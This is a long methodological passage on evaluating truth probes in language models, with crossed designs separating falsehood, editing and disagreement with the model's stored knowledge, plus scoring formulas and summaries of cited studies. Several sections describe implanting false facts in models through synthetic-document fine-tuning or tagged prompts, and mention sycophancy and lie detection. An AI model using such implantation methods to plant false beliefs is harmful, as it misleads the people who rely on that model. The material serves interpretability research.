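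Truth probes have no standard reading position. Ying and colleagues compared the last token, the average over tokens, and all tokens separately, and chose the average based on how well their probes transferred between domains. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) got its best truthfulness result for a LLaMA model from the last token, with an AUROC of 0.957. Averaging over the answer's tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.016, and using the highest-scoring token lowered it by 0.051. The paper attributes the larger loss to applying a direction fitted at the last token to every token. An experimenter comparing reading positions should therefore train a separate probe for each.

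### Matching the side edit to the claim edit

A claim edit that is larger or more surprising than the side edit may lower the score more for that reason alone. *Decodability Is Not Validity* acknowledges that its synonym swaps in restaurant reviews were smaller than the human rewrites they were controls for. Such controls may underestimate how much a larger edit would move the score by its size alone.

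The two edits should match in token length and probability, as with true and false edits to the claim. For a false side detail, the model must also have learned the side fact, or the false version won't contradict anything it has stored. The side fact also must not be evidence for the claim. Replacing "Wilson" with "Taft" gives little evidence about which country the United States declared war on, but changing the side sentence to "Congress rejected the declaration" would be evidence against the claim.

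Matching edits by size isn't enough if they differ in kind. In student essays, Bsharat and colleagues had a Claude Haiku model identify the AI-edited sentences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 22.0% to 65.5% as the share of edited sentences grew from 15% to 40%. It fell to 52.7% at 50%, then rose to 69.7% at 60%. The 50% stage was the only one in which the editing model shortened sentences. Each stage fixed both the kind of edit and the share of sentences edited, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but a larger share alone would not explain the fall.

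### Evidence on irrelevant text and harmless edits

No published study seems to have run the four-version design on a truth probe. In the closest one, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues placed premises before a statement and measured how the premises changed a probe's estimate of whether the statement was correct. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and has winter in December. The researchers then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters.

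They divided each change by the change that the relevant premises caused. The table gives the results for logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, at the layer with the highest accuracy.

| Dataset | Premises in the probe's training data | Unrelated premises | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | No | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Descriptions of pictures | No | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| School science questions | Yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |
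| Descriptions of pictures | Yes | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A value near 1 means that irrelevant text moved the estimate about as much as relevant text did. A probe with a value near 1 can still respond to content. On the science questions, relevant premises raised the average estimate for correct answers from 0.50 to 0.78 and lowered it for wrong answers to 0.24, even for the probe trained without premises. The ratio counts changes in either direction as positive, so random fluctuations add up instead of canceling.

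The baseline also had no premises, so the ratio includes the effect of putting any text before the statement. The four-version design avoids this because every version has the same sentences apart from the edits. Still, the results are a good reason to test irrelevant spans, and they suggest that training a probe on statements in context makes it less sensitive to such spans. The models are several years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

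Evidence on harmless edits also comes from classifiers that detect AI-written text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents before and after professionals edited them under guidelines that required preserving the meaning. The documents came from an editing service for academics and others who are not native English speakers. Thirteen detectors scored both versions from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

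| Detector | Average change in score | Change in documents flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | −0.108 | −10.7 percentage points |
| RADAR | −0.037 | −4.7 |
| LastDE+ | +0.027 | +5.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | +0.032 | +4.6 |

The same edits made some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely. The shifts also tended to grow with the amount of editing. For MAGE, the average change was −0.032 in the least edited fifth of documents and −0.214 in the most edited fifth. Only seven of the 13 detectors shifted enough to meet the study's threshold for practical significance, and the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts.

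These detectors are supposed to respond to how someone wrote a text, so their sensitivity to style is less surprising than it would be in a truth probe. But the results show that meaning-preserving edits can shift a classifier's scores, and that the direction of the shift depends on the classifier. An experimenter therefore can't correct one probe's scores by subtracting the effect that an edit had on another probe's scores.

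### Checking that an edit preserved the meaning

An editor told to preserve meaning may still change it. Yang and Wang instructed GPT-6-Luna to make papers more convincing without changing any facts, the strength of any claim or who gets credit for what. An automatic check compared numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables. A second language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, then judged whether the meaning had changed, without seeing the acceptance scores.

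None of the 28 rewrites of whole papers in their pilot passed. The rewrites changed hedges, qualified claims of novelty differently, or confused what the researchers had intended with what they had achieved. Of 4,712 checkable edits to single paragraphs, 70.5% passed. A long rewrite has more chances to fail. If each paragraph passed independently with probability 0.705, only 3% of ten-paragraph rewrites would pass. It is therefore safer to edit one short span at a time when testing a truth probe.

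Deleting text was harder to do cleanly. When the writer removed a single experimental result from a paper, only 102 of 198 deletions passed both checks. One of the researchers examined 20 of those 102 and judged six invalid because they left problems such as an empty heading or a wrong count of experiments. The same researcher found no errors in 20 paragraph edits that had passed, but with such a small sample, their true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

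A second checker catches some of the first one's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had passed, and the researcher agreed that 13 of them were invalid. These counts don't show how many errors both models missed. Yang and Wang also planted 20 changes to claims, hedges, attributions or aims, and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all of them.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* ran a larger test of this kind, adding known errors to edits that two language-model judges had already accepted. The table shows how often both judges accepted the edits again. Each figure is based on 50 edits.

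| Planted error | Product reviews, edits to negation | Product reviews, edits to first person | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Opinion reversed | 6% | 8% | Not tested |
| Occupation changed | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| Words garbled | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Minor fact changed | 70% | 88% | 52% |

The judges were good at rejecting edits that changed the property the probe was meant to measure, such as opinion or occupation. They accepted most minor factual changes, partly because the rules allowed small changes in meaning and some of the planted changes were trivial. In a truth experiment, changing a minor fact makes a side detail false, so under these rules the set of harmless rewrites would include falsehoods.

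Suppose that 10% of side rewrites introduce a false detail, such as an invented figure, and that the judges accept edits at the rates in the negation column. They would pass 70% of the rewrites with a false detail and 86% of the others. About 8% of the accepted rewrites would still contain a false detail, so the check would hardly help. A better check would be to list every fact in the side sentence and ask about each one separately. The experimenter can then plant false details in some rewrites to find out how many this check misses.

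## Separating falsehood from disagreement with the model

The controls described so far can show that a probe is not simply detecting edits. They can't show whether it detects false claims or claims that contradict the model's stored knowledge. If that knowledge is correct for every fact in the dataset, false claims contradict it and true claims match it in all four cells of the two-by-two table. A probe that detects disagreement with the model then scores as well as one that detects truth.

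Falsehood and disagreement with the model differ only on claims the model gets wrong. Suppose half the claims in a dataset are true, and the model either accepts or rejects each one, judging 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones correctly. A probe that perfectly tracks disagreement would then have an AUROC for truth of 0.90. It would look like a good, slightly noisy truth probe, but it would be wrong about every claim the model gets wrong.

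### Eight cells instead of four

Adding disagreement as a third factor doubles the number of cells. To fill them all, an experimenter needs some questions that the model answers correctly and some that it gets wrong. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* gives an example of a wrong answer. When asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, the model answers "malaria", but a real passage about Tesla's life says it was cholera.

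The table uses this question and the earlier one about World War I. The passages about cholera and about war on Germany in 1917 are real, and the other examples are invented.

| Text | Claim | Model's own answer | Example | Where to get such passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | True | Agrees | War on Germany in April 1917 | Ordinary text about facts the model knows |
| Unedited | True | Disagrees | Tesla contracted cholera | Real documents that correct the model |
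| Unedited | False | Agrees | A biographer's mistake: Tesla contracted malaria | Misconceptions and errors that the model shares |
| Unedited | False | Disagrees | A writer's mistake: war on Germany in May 1915 | Natural errors that the model does not share |
| Edited | True | Agrees | "Germany" becomes "the German Empire" | Harmless edits to text about known facts |
| Edited | True | Disagrees | "Cholera" becomes "Asiatic cholera" | Harmless edits to documents that correct the model |
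| Edited | False | Agrees | "Cholera" becomes "malaria" | Passages edited to state the model's own wrong answer |
| Edited | False | Disagrees | "Germany" becomes "Taiwan" | Ordinary substituted passages |

A question that the model answers correctly can fill only the four cells where the claim is true and agrees with the model, or is false and disagrees with it. A question that the model answers wrongly can fill six cells. It can't fill the two where a true claim agrees with the model, because a true claim always contradicts a wrong answer.

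Questions that a model gets wrong probably tend to concern less familiar subjects, so comparing true passages that agree with the model and true passages that correct it also compares familiar subjects with obscure ones. Editing one passage in several ways avoids this. The Tesla passage could be edited to say "Asiatic cholera", "malaria" or "typhoid fever". The typhoid version is false and contradicts the model. The malaria version is also false but does not contradict the model, and the cholera version contradicts the model but is true.

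A model that answers "malaria" will usually also assign that word a higher probability in the passage than "typhoid fever", so here too the experimenter should use a smaller model or a neutral sentence to match the probabilities.

The experimenter should also check whether the original passage already mentions the model's wrong answer. In another real example, the passage says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show with Beyoncé as a guest, and the model's answer is Beyoncé. Replacing "Coldplay" with "Beyoncé" would make the passage name her as both headliner and guest. In the conflicts found for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the passage contained the wrong answer in 5% to 28% of cases, depending on the dataset. The model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the passage mentioned it.

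The cell for unedited false text that agrees with the model is the hardest to fill. Misconceptions are a natural source, but the experimenter has to test which ones each model accepts, and better models will presumably accept fewer. No published study seems to have tested a truth probe on all eight cells.

### Measuring disagreement

The same passage can agree with one model and contradict another, so the experimenter has to label disagreement separately for each model. To do this, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* collected closed-book answers and discarded the correct ones, using a classifier trained to judge whether two short answers mean the same thing. A second classifier then discarded answers that the passage supported, such as one of several correct answers. The table shows how many conflicts remained in the five datasets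 other than Natural Questions.

| | NewsQA | HotpotQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 4,212 | 5,901 | 10,507 | 7,785 | 16,980 |
| Conflicts with Llama 2 7B | 3,475 (82%) | 4,061 (69%) | 7,007 (67%) | 2,555 (33%) | 4,775 (28%) |
| Conflicts with Mistral-7B | 3,392 (80%) | 3,834 (65%) | 6,674 (63%) | 2,119 (27%) | 4,019 (24%) |
| Conflicts with Mixtral-8x7B | 3,272 (78%) | 3,344 (57%) | 5,980 (57%) | 1,185 (15%) | 2,435 (14%) |

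Unedited passages that correct a model are therefore plentiful, at least for models of this generation. They would also make a cleaner version of Zhao and colleagues' conflict probes possible, since both classes of passage would be unedited.

Some of these conflicts don't involve a stored belief, though. The Coldplay question is about who performed at "this year's halftime show" but doesn't give the year, so no model could identify the show. Such questions may account for part of the high rate in NewsQA, whose questions are about particular news stories. Experimenters should keep only questions that have a definite answer without the passage.

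*Task Matters* applies a stricter filter. It starts from questions with at least two documented answers and asks the model whether each answer is correct, in several wordings. A question stays in the dataset only if the model accepts the same answer every time and rejects the alternative. The repetition guards against sycophancy, because models tend to say yes to whatever answer the user proposes. The paper treats the result as a lower bound on what the model believes, and doesn't claim that the filter removes sycophancy entirely.

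The open models each started with about 13,700 questions.

| Model | Questions kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 177 | 1% |
| OLMo2-13B | 456 | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2,893 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,217 | 45% |

GPT-5.2 kept 7,250 questions. Qwen2.5-7B kept 35 times as many as OLMo2-7B, and differences in knowledge alone are unlikely to explain that gap. If a model answers yes too readily, it will accept both answers to a question, and the question is dropped regardless of what the model has learned.

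A model's yes-or-no verdict can also differ from the answer it chooses. In a later test, Mistral-7B read a passage that supported the answer it had accepted, then had to choose among four options from its own knowledge. It chose the accepted answer only 47% to 55% of the time, depending on how forcefully the instruction to use its own knowledge was worded. It is therefore safer to ask the open question in several wordings and then check that the model also rejects the passage's answer.

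The model must not see the passage while answering. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it repeated its earlier answer 89% of the time after a supporting passage but 34% after a plausible contradicting one.

Some questions will produce no stable answer and belong in a separate group. This procedure fits the definition by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who call a claim true for a model if the model's stored knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if it does not sufficiently support either. Their "false" is what this design calls disagreement.

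### Holding the text fixed

Even carefully matched edits change the text. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the passage the same and varying what the model believes.

The simplest way to separate falsehood from disagreement with the model is to compare two models that know different things. Each model needs its own probe, because their activations are not comparable. The scores also need a common scale, such as the one in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which sets the average score of false statements to 0 and that of true statements to 1. The following scores are invented, and both passages are true.

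| Passage | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| States a fact only A knows | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| States a fact only B knows | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Let d be the amount that disagreement lowers the score, and m the amount by which A's scores exceed B's for other reasons. The first row gives m + d = 0.4 and the second gives m − d = −0.2, so d = 0.3 and m = 0.1. Differences between the passages cancel because each comparison is within a row.

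The TriviaQA counts imply that at least 1,370 passages conflict with Llama 2 7B but not with Mixtral, so suitable questions exist in at least that direction. Passages that conflict only with Mixtral, the stronger model, will be rarer, so two models of similar ability with different training data would work better.

The alternative is to change one model's belief. *Believe It or Not* did this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presuppose a false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents taught the model that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The false facts ranged from plausible recent events to blatant errors such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

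The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the edited model's activations, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted fact and one with the correct fact. The implant counted as successful only if the probe labeled the implanted statement true and the correct one false. It did so for most implanted facts, but not for the most blatantly false ones. Editing the model did not change which statements were true, so the probe was tracking something in the model rather than the facts.

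Prompting also reversed the probe's labels for most facts. The researchers wrote 20 prompts meant to convince the model of each false fact and used the most effective one. The prompt did not change the model's weights, and the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. A probe that tracked disagreement with stored knowledge should therefore have kept labeling the claim false, but this probe seems to have responded to what the model accepted in context.

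Role-play prompts have much less effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompting a model to speak as a historical figure changed its statements but changed its representation of truth little. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play such figures raised the scores of false claims the figures would have believed by only 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. The difference may be that a role only specifies who is speaking, while the prompts in *Believe It or Not* included arguments that the claim was true.

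In a harder test in *Believe It or Not*, the researchers looked for any direction that still separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on statements about all but one of these 60 topics. When the held-out topic was an implanted falsehood, the probes usually recognized it, but they failed on every invented event dated after the model's training ended and on three of the five dated shortly before then.

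The probes caught some falsehoods, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. An analysis of one probe found that it responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. When the training data didn't include the implanted true facts, the probes caught more of the false events dated before the end of the model's training. Some of their apparent success at detecting falsehood therefore depended on leaving out the true facts as a control.

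Fine-tuning also makes it harder to choose a probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared truth directions before and after fine-tuning that made a model broadly misaligned. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.58. A drop in the original probe's accuracy could therefore mean the direction had moved, so an experimenter should report results for both the original probe and a retrained one.

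Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, try to avoid fine-tuning a new model for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its document. The model then tends to treat a new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on such facts without citing the prompt 9% of the time, compared with 86% for a model trained on 10,000 facts.

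The researchers translated the models' activations into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. The original model showed more of these terms when it processed text based on a false fact in the tag. The trained model treated the false fact like a true one. Both models processed text written by the trained model, so differences in wording can't explain the result.

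This approach suits a crossed design because a line of prompt can switch a belief on or off without changing the weights, and every false fact in the collection has a matching true one. Putting an unrelated fact in the tag would control for the extra text. But the measurement did not use a truth probe, and the trained model's new beliefs still held up less often under pressure than those of models fine-tuned on a single fact.

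### Invented entities

A passage about invented people and places contradicts nothing in the model's stored knowledge. Replacing one invented name with another throughout such a passage changes the text without making it false or creating a disagreement with the model. If the swap still lowers a probe's score, the probe is responding to something else about the names or the edit.

Realistic passages of this kind take a lot of work to make. *MemoReason* started from 100 Wikipedia introductions and replaced every name, number and date with an invented value of the same type, following rules that kept totals and timelines consistent. It used web and Wikipedia searches to check that the invented names did not already exist. Annotating the templates took about two hours per document. Changing every entity matters because a passage that mixes real and invented names can still conflict with what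 the model knows.

Single sentences are easier to produce, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated thousands, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often labeled these sentences true or false with high confidence, even when the researchers added a method that let the probes abstain. A probe trained with these sentences as a third class did better. The sentences have no definite truth value, so they don't belong in any of the eight cells. They show how a probe behaves when the model has no belief, although the probe may only be reacting to the strange names.

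### How memory could produce a truth signal

A truth signal may itself come from a comparison with memory. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the small transformers they trained on pairs of facts. Each fact consists of a subject x, such as "the capital of France", and an attribute y, such as "Paris". The model first memorizes the usual attribute of each subject, written g(x). Attention then adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute:

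sum = −α₁e(x) + β₁u(g(x)) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂u(y)

The vector e represents a token as an input, and u represents it as a predicted output. g⁻¹(y) is the subject that usually goes with y, and the α and β values are positive. If y is the memorized attribute, then g(x) = y and g⁻¹(y) = x, so the terms offset each other. When every α and β equals 1, they cancel completely. If y is another attribute, four different vectors remain, with a combined length of 2.

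The network then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. Suppose the rest of the activation is a constant vector of length 1, at right angles to the other four. This vector still has length 1 after a match, but rescaling shrinks it to 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a mismatch. A linear probe can detect this difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no linear probe could separate true from false facts at the attribute in this network.

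In experiments with a trained one-layer model, memorization took about 1,000 batches of training data, and the linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches.

In this model, "true" means only that the attribute matches the one that training data usually paired with the subject. If the training data had usually paired Tesla's illness with malaria, the word "cholera" would produce a mismatch. A probe reading this signal would perfectly track disagreement with what the model had learned, but it would misjudge truth wherever the model had learned something false.

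Ravfogel and colleagues think their mechanism is probably not the only way large models represent truth. Their tests on Llama-3-8B confirmed some of the mechanism's predicted effects. For instance, putting two false sentences before a statement, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable. The tests did not confirm the cancellation itself.

A large model might also have stored other facts that count against a wrong answer, such as when cholera was spreading near Tesla's hometown. A signal that combined these facts could be right where the model's usual answer was wrong. That signal would still depend on what the model had stored or could read in the passage.

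### How the passage changes the belief

A passage may also change the model's answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, models given documents with the correct answer kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. A probe at the end of a passage may therefore reflect a belief that the passage produced, even if the claim contradicted the model's answer beforehand.

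Schouten and colleagues tested whether probes follow what a text asserts or the model's own assessment of it. In experiments that placed premises before a statement, they also varied whether the text called the premises "correct" or "incorrect". If the model uses these labels, supporting premises should raise its confidence in the statement only when they are called "correct". If it relies on its own assessment of the premises, its estimate should be the same under either label.

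The table gives the average probability that a supported statement is true, as estimated by the most accurate logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B. The training data for these probes included premises.

| Premises | School science questions | Descriptions of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Described as correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Described as incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |

On the science questions, the estimate mostly followed the text. The model had probably learned facts such as New York's location in the northern hemisphere, but calling them incorrect still removed most of their effect on the estimate. On the picture descriptions, the word "incorrect" made little difference. Stored knowledge of the premises can't explain this, because the model could not see the pictures. The probe more likely responded to related words in the premise and the statement.

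Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises, so choosing a different layer does not isolate stored knowledge. They also compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that in the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions, the probe's estimate depended more on whether the text called a premise correct. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own evaluation.

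Longer contexts can reverse the signal. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that claims represented as factual at the start of a conversation could become represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes mainly affected the topics under discussion, and even replaying a script written by another model could cause them.

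An experimenter should measure the model's answer before and after it reads the passage. If a false passage changes the answer and gets a high truth score, the probe may be correctly detecting the model's new belief. Using short passages with the same supporting sentences in every version makes such changes less likely.

### Whether following the model is a failure

A probe that follows the model's beliefs fails where it would be most useful to someone checking documents. It would classify misconceptions that the model shares as true and documents that correct the model's errors as false. It would also be unreliable for recent events, since a true report may contradict what the model learned earlier.

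*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested a truth probe on answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B to TriviaQA questions. The probe labeled 80% of the answers true, but only 64% of those were correct, so about 29% of all the answers were wrong but labeled true. The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors reflected a settled belief, because each answer was a random sample and some could be guesses that the model would not repeat.

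The defense of such a probe is that it reads activations, which depend only on the text and the model's weights. If the weights contain only the wrong answer and the passage offers no further evidence, the activations cannot reveal the right one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore argue that a probe should recover the model's knowledge, and that labels based on the facts are an imperfect substitute. Belief is also the more useful target for detecting lies, because a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is not lying.

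When a probe classifies an implanted false fact as true, *Believe It or Not* treats the result as evidence that the model believes the fact. This assumes that the probe follows belief, and the probe result alone can't establish both the belief and the assumption. The behavioral tests provide separate evidence for belief, because the fine-tuned models used most of the implanted facts in new tasks and defended them in debates. Prompting is still a difficulty, because the probe also classified prompted claims as true even though the model soon gave them up.

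The defense does not excuse every error on questions that the model gets wrong. A model that usually answers "malaria" may still give the correct answer, "cholera", in three of 20 samples, or choose it when asked to compare the two. The activations could then contain evidence for the right answer that a good probe might detect. The experimenter can sort the wrong answers by how consistently the model gives them. If the model's answers vary and the probe does no better than the most common one, the probe is missing information that the activations may contain. If the model gives the same wrong answer under every wording and rejects the right one, it is much less reasonable to expect the probe to do better.

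A probe that only reproduces the model's closed-book answer adds little when the model outputs that answer, because a user could just ask for it. The probe is useful when the model encodes one answer and outputs another. Even then, the choice of layer matters. Jayabahu trained probes only on cases in which the game called for the true answer, then tested them on cases in which it called for the false one. In the middle layers, the probes still identified the true answer, but in later layers they gave the opposite answer.

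## Scoring the cells and reading the pattern

An experimenter can find out which property a probe tracks by comparing its outputs in each cell with those of three ideal probes, one that responds only to truth, one only to alteration and one only to disagreement. Real probes rarely match an ideal one exactly, so the experimenter also needs to score how close they come.

### What each ideal probe would output

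A probe flags a passage when it labels the passage false.

| Text | Claim | Model's own answer | Truth tracker | Alteration tracker | Disagreement tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | True | Agrees | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Unedited | True | Disagrees | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Unedited | False | Agrees | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Unedited | False | Disagrees | Flag | No flag | Flag |
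| Edited | True | Agrees | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Edited | True | Disagrees | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| Edited | False | Agrees | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Edited | False | Disagrees | Flag | Flag | Flag |

All three trackers give the same output only in the top and bottom rows, which are the cells of an ordinary substitution dataset. Any two of them differ in four of the other six rows.

An experimenter who can't fill all eight cells should start with the three cells that only one tracker flags. Only the truth tracker flags unedited false passages that the model believes. Only the alteration tracker flags edited passages that are true and match the model's beliefs. Only the disagreement tracker flags unedited true passages that contradict the model's beliefs.

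*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) made a similar comparison using models' answers instead of passages. A model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so Lu collected cases where the model's judgment was wrong. When the model was confident in that judgment, probes trained to detect correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu concluded that a probe can transfer to new tasks without detecting correctness.

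### Scores from flag rates

A design with two factors, editing and falsehood, has four cells. Let a, b, c and d be the percentages of passages that the probe flags in each cell.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | a | b |
| Edited | c | d |

A cell's accuracy is its flag rate if its claims are false, and 100 minus its flag rate if they are true. The other scores combine results from more than one cell.

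| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Diagonal accuracy | (100 − a + d) / 2 |
| Off-diagonal accuracy | (100 − c + b) / 2 |
| Falsehood effect | ((b − a) + (d − c)) / 2 |
| Edit effect | ((c − a) + (d − b)) / 2 |
| Interaction | (d − c) − (b − a) |

The falsehood effect is the rise in the flag rate from true to false claims, measured separately in unedited and edited passages and then averaged. The edit effect is the rise from unedited to edited passages, measured separately for true and false claims and then averaged. The interaction is how much more the flag rate rises from true to false claims in edited passages than in unedited ones.

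Some researchers define the interaction as half this amount. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of small language models, codes each factor as −1 or +1 and subtracts the average result where the product of two factors is −1 from the average where it is +1. The main effects are the same as those from the formulas above, but anyone comparing interactions across studies needs to check which definition each one uses.

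### Three probes with the same ordinary accuracy

The following flag rates, in percent, are invented.

| Probe | Unedited, true | Unedited, false | Edited, true | Edited, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 88 | 10 | 95 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 92 | 95 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 10 | 95 |

The crossed design can distinguish the three probes, but an ordinary substitution dataset can't, because all three flag 5% of the unedited true passages and 95% of the edited false ones.

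| Probe | Diagonal accuracy | Off-diagonal accuracy | Falsehood effect | Edit effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 89% | 84 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 95% | 8.5% | 3.5 | 86.5 | −1 |
| C | 95% | 51% | 46 | 44 | 78 |

For probe A, a false claim raises the flag rate by 83 points in unedited text and 85 points in edited text, so the falsehood effect averages 84 points. Probe A responds mainly to falsehood, while probe B responds almost entirely to editing.

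The formulas also show why both kinds of accuracy are necessary:

diagonal accuracy = 50 + (falsehood effect + edit effect) / 2

off-diagonal accuracy = 50 + (falsehood effect − edit effect) / 2

We can learn only the sum of the two effects from the diagonal cells, and only their difference from the off-diagonal cells. The sum is 90 for every probe here. C's two effects are nearly equal, so its off-diagonal accuracy is close to 50%.

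C flags 10% of the edited true passages and 12% of the unedited false ones, so its 51% doesn't come from guessing, which would flag about half the passages in each of these off-diagonal cells. The model believes all the unedited falsehoods in C's test, so the only claims that contradict its beliefs are in the edited false cell, the only cell where C flags most passages. A probe that perfectly tracked disagreement with the model would flag every passage in that cell and none in the others, giving a falsehood effect of 50, an edit effect of 50 and an interaction of 100. C's scores of 46, 44 and 78 follow the same pattern.

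A probe that catches only planted falsehoods could also explain these flag rates, because in these four cells a claim contradicts the model exactly when the passage is both edited and false. More passages of the same four kinds would not distinguish the two explanations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* has a related limitation. It tested only 16 of the 32 combinations of five design choices, which was enough to separate the individual and pairwise effects but left some effects of three or more choices mixed with others. Repeating the same runs can't separate them.

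C's experimenter should therefore add unedited falsehoods that the model rejects. A disagreement tracker will flag nearly all of them, whereas a detector of planted falsehoods will flag hardly any. Once all eight cells are filled, the experimenter can calculate a disagreement effect like the other two, by averaging the four comparisons in which only disagreement changes. An ideal tracker has an effect of 100 for its own property and 0 for the other two.

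### AUROC with one factor held fixed

Flag rates depend on the threshold, while AUROC uses only the ranking of the scores. In the calculations below, a higher score means a passage is more likely to be false, the reverse of a truth score.

The AUROC for falsehood with editing held fixed measures how often a false passage outranks a true one when both are unedited or both are edited. The experimenter calculates it separately for unedited and edited text, then averages the two values. The AUROC for editing with falsehood held fixed measures how often an edited passage outranks an unedited one when both are true or both are false. A probe that perfectly tracks truth scores 1 on the first AUROC and 0.5 on the second, while a probe that perfectly tracks editing scores 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second.

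Opposite effects can cancel here too, so *Decodability Is Not Validity* averages each value's distance from 0.5, ignoring its direction.

*Social Priors* tested its truth probe in this way, holding negation fixed instead of editing. The AUROC for truth was 1.0 among both affirmative and negated statements. This shows that the probe ranks true statements above false ones within each kind, but it does not show that the two kinds get similar scores overall.

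The off-diagonal AUROC is the probability that the probe scores an unedited false passage higher than an edited true one. In these cells, the AUROC for one label is 1 minus the AUROC for the other, as Jayabahu shows for a similar pair of labels. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for falsehood therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for editing.

If the four cells are the same size, the AUROC for the whole table is the average of four AUROCs, each comparing false passages with true ones. A probe that tracks only alteration scores 0.5 when both sets of passages are unedited and 0.5 when both are edited. It scores 1 when the false passages are edited and the true ones are not (the diagonal cells), and 0 when the true passages are edited and the false ones are not (the off-diagonal cells). Its AUROC for the whole table is therefore 0.5.

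*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses comparisons like these outside truth probing, for classifiers that score comments for toxicity. Comments that mention a particular group take the place of edited passages, and toxic comments take the place of false ones. The paper tests an early version of the Perspective API classifier on artificial sentences. Among sentences with the word "homosexual", the classifier separated toxic from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When harmless sentences with the word were compared with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, the AUROC was 0.43, so the harmless sentence got the higher score more often than not.

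### The score shift per edit

AUROC doesn't measure how far an edit moves a score. *Decodability Is Not Validity* measures this with a ratio, which for a truth probe is

relative shift = average change from an edit that preserves the claim's truth / average gap between false and true passages

A value of 0 means editing has no average effect on the score, and 1 means an edit moves the score as far as a change from true to false would.

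In the earlier example about the declaration of war, replacing "Wilson" with "Taft" moved the score toward false by 0.6 when the country was right and by 0.3 when it was wrong, an average of 0.45. The two versions with a true claim averaged a truth score of 1.7, and the two with a false claim averaged −1.65, a gap of 3.35. The relative shift was 0.45 / 3.35, or about 0.13.

The gap has to be measured on data where editing and falsehood are unrelated. If the false passages are mostly edited, the gap includes part of the edit effect, and the relative shift looks smaller than it is.

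The ratio is also unreliable for a probe that barely responds to falsehood. With the flag rates from the invented example in place of scores, the relative shift is 0.07 for A, 0.96 for C and 24.7 for B. If B's falsehood effect were 1.5 points instead of 3.5, its relative shift would be 57.7. For this reason, *Decodability Is Not Validity* restricts its analysis to probes that detect their target well. It also reports that dividing by the typical spread of scores within a cell instead ranked the probes similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.87.

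### Mixed scores and reversed scores

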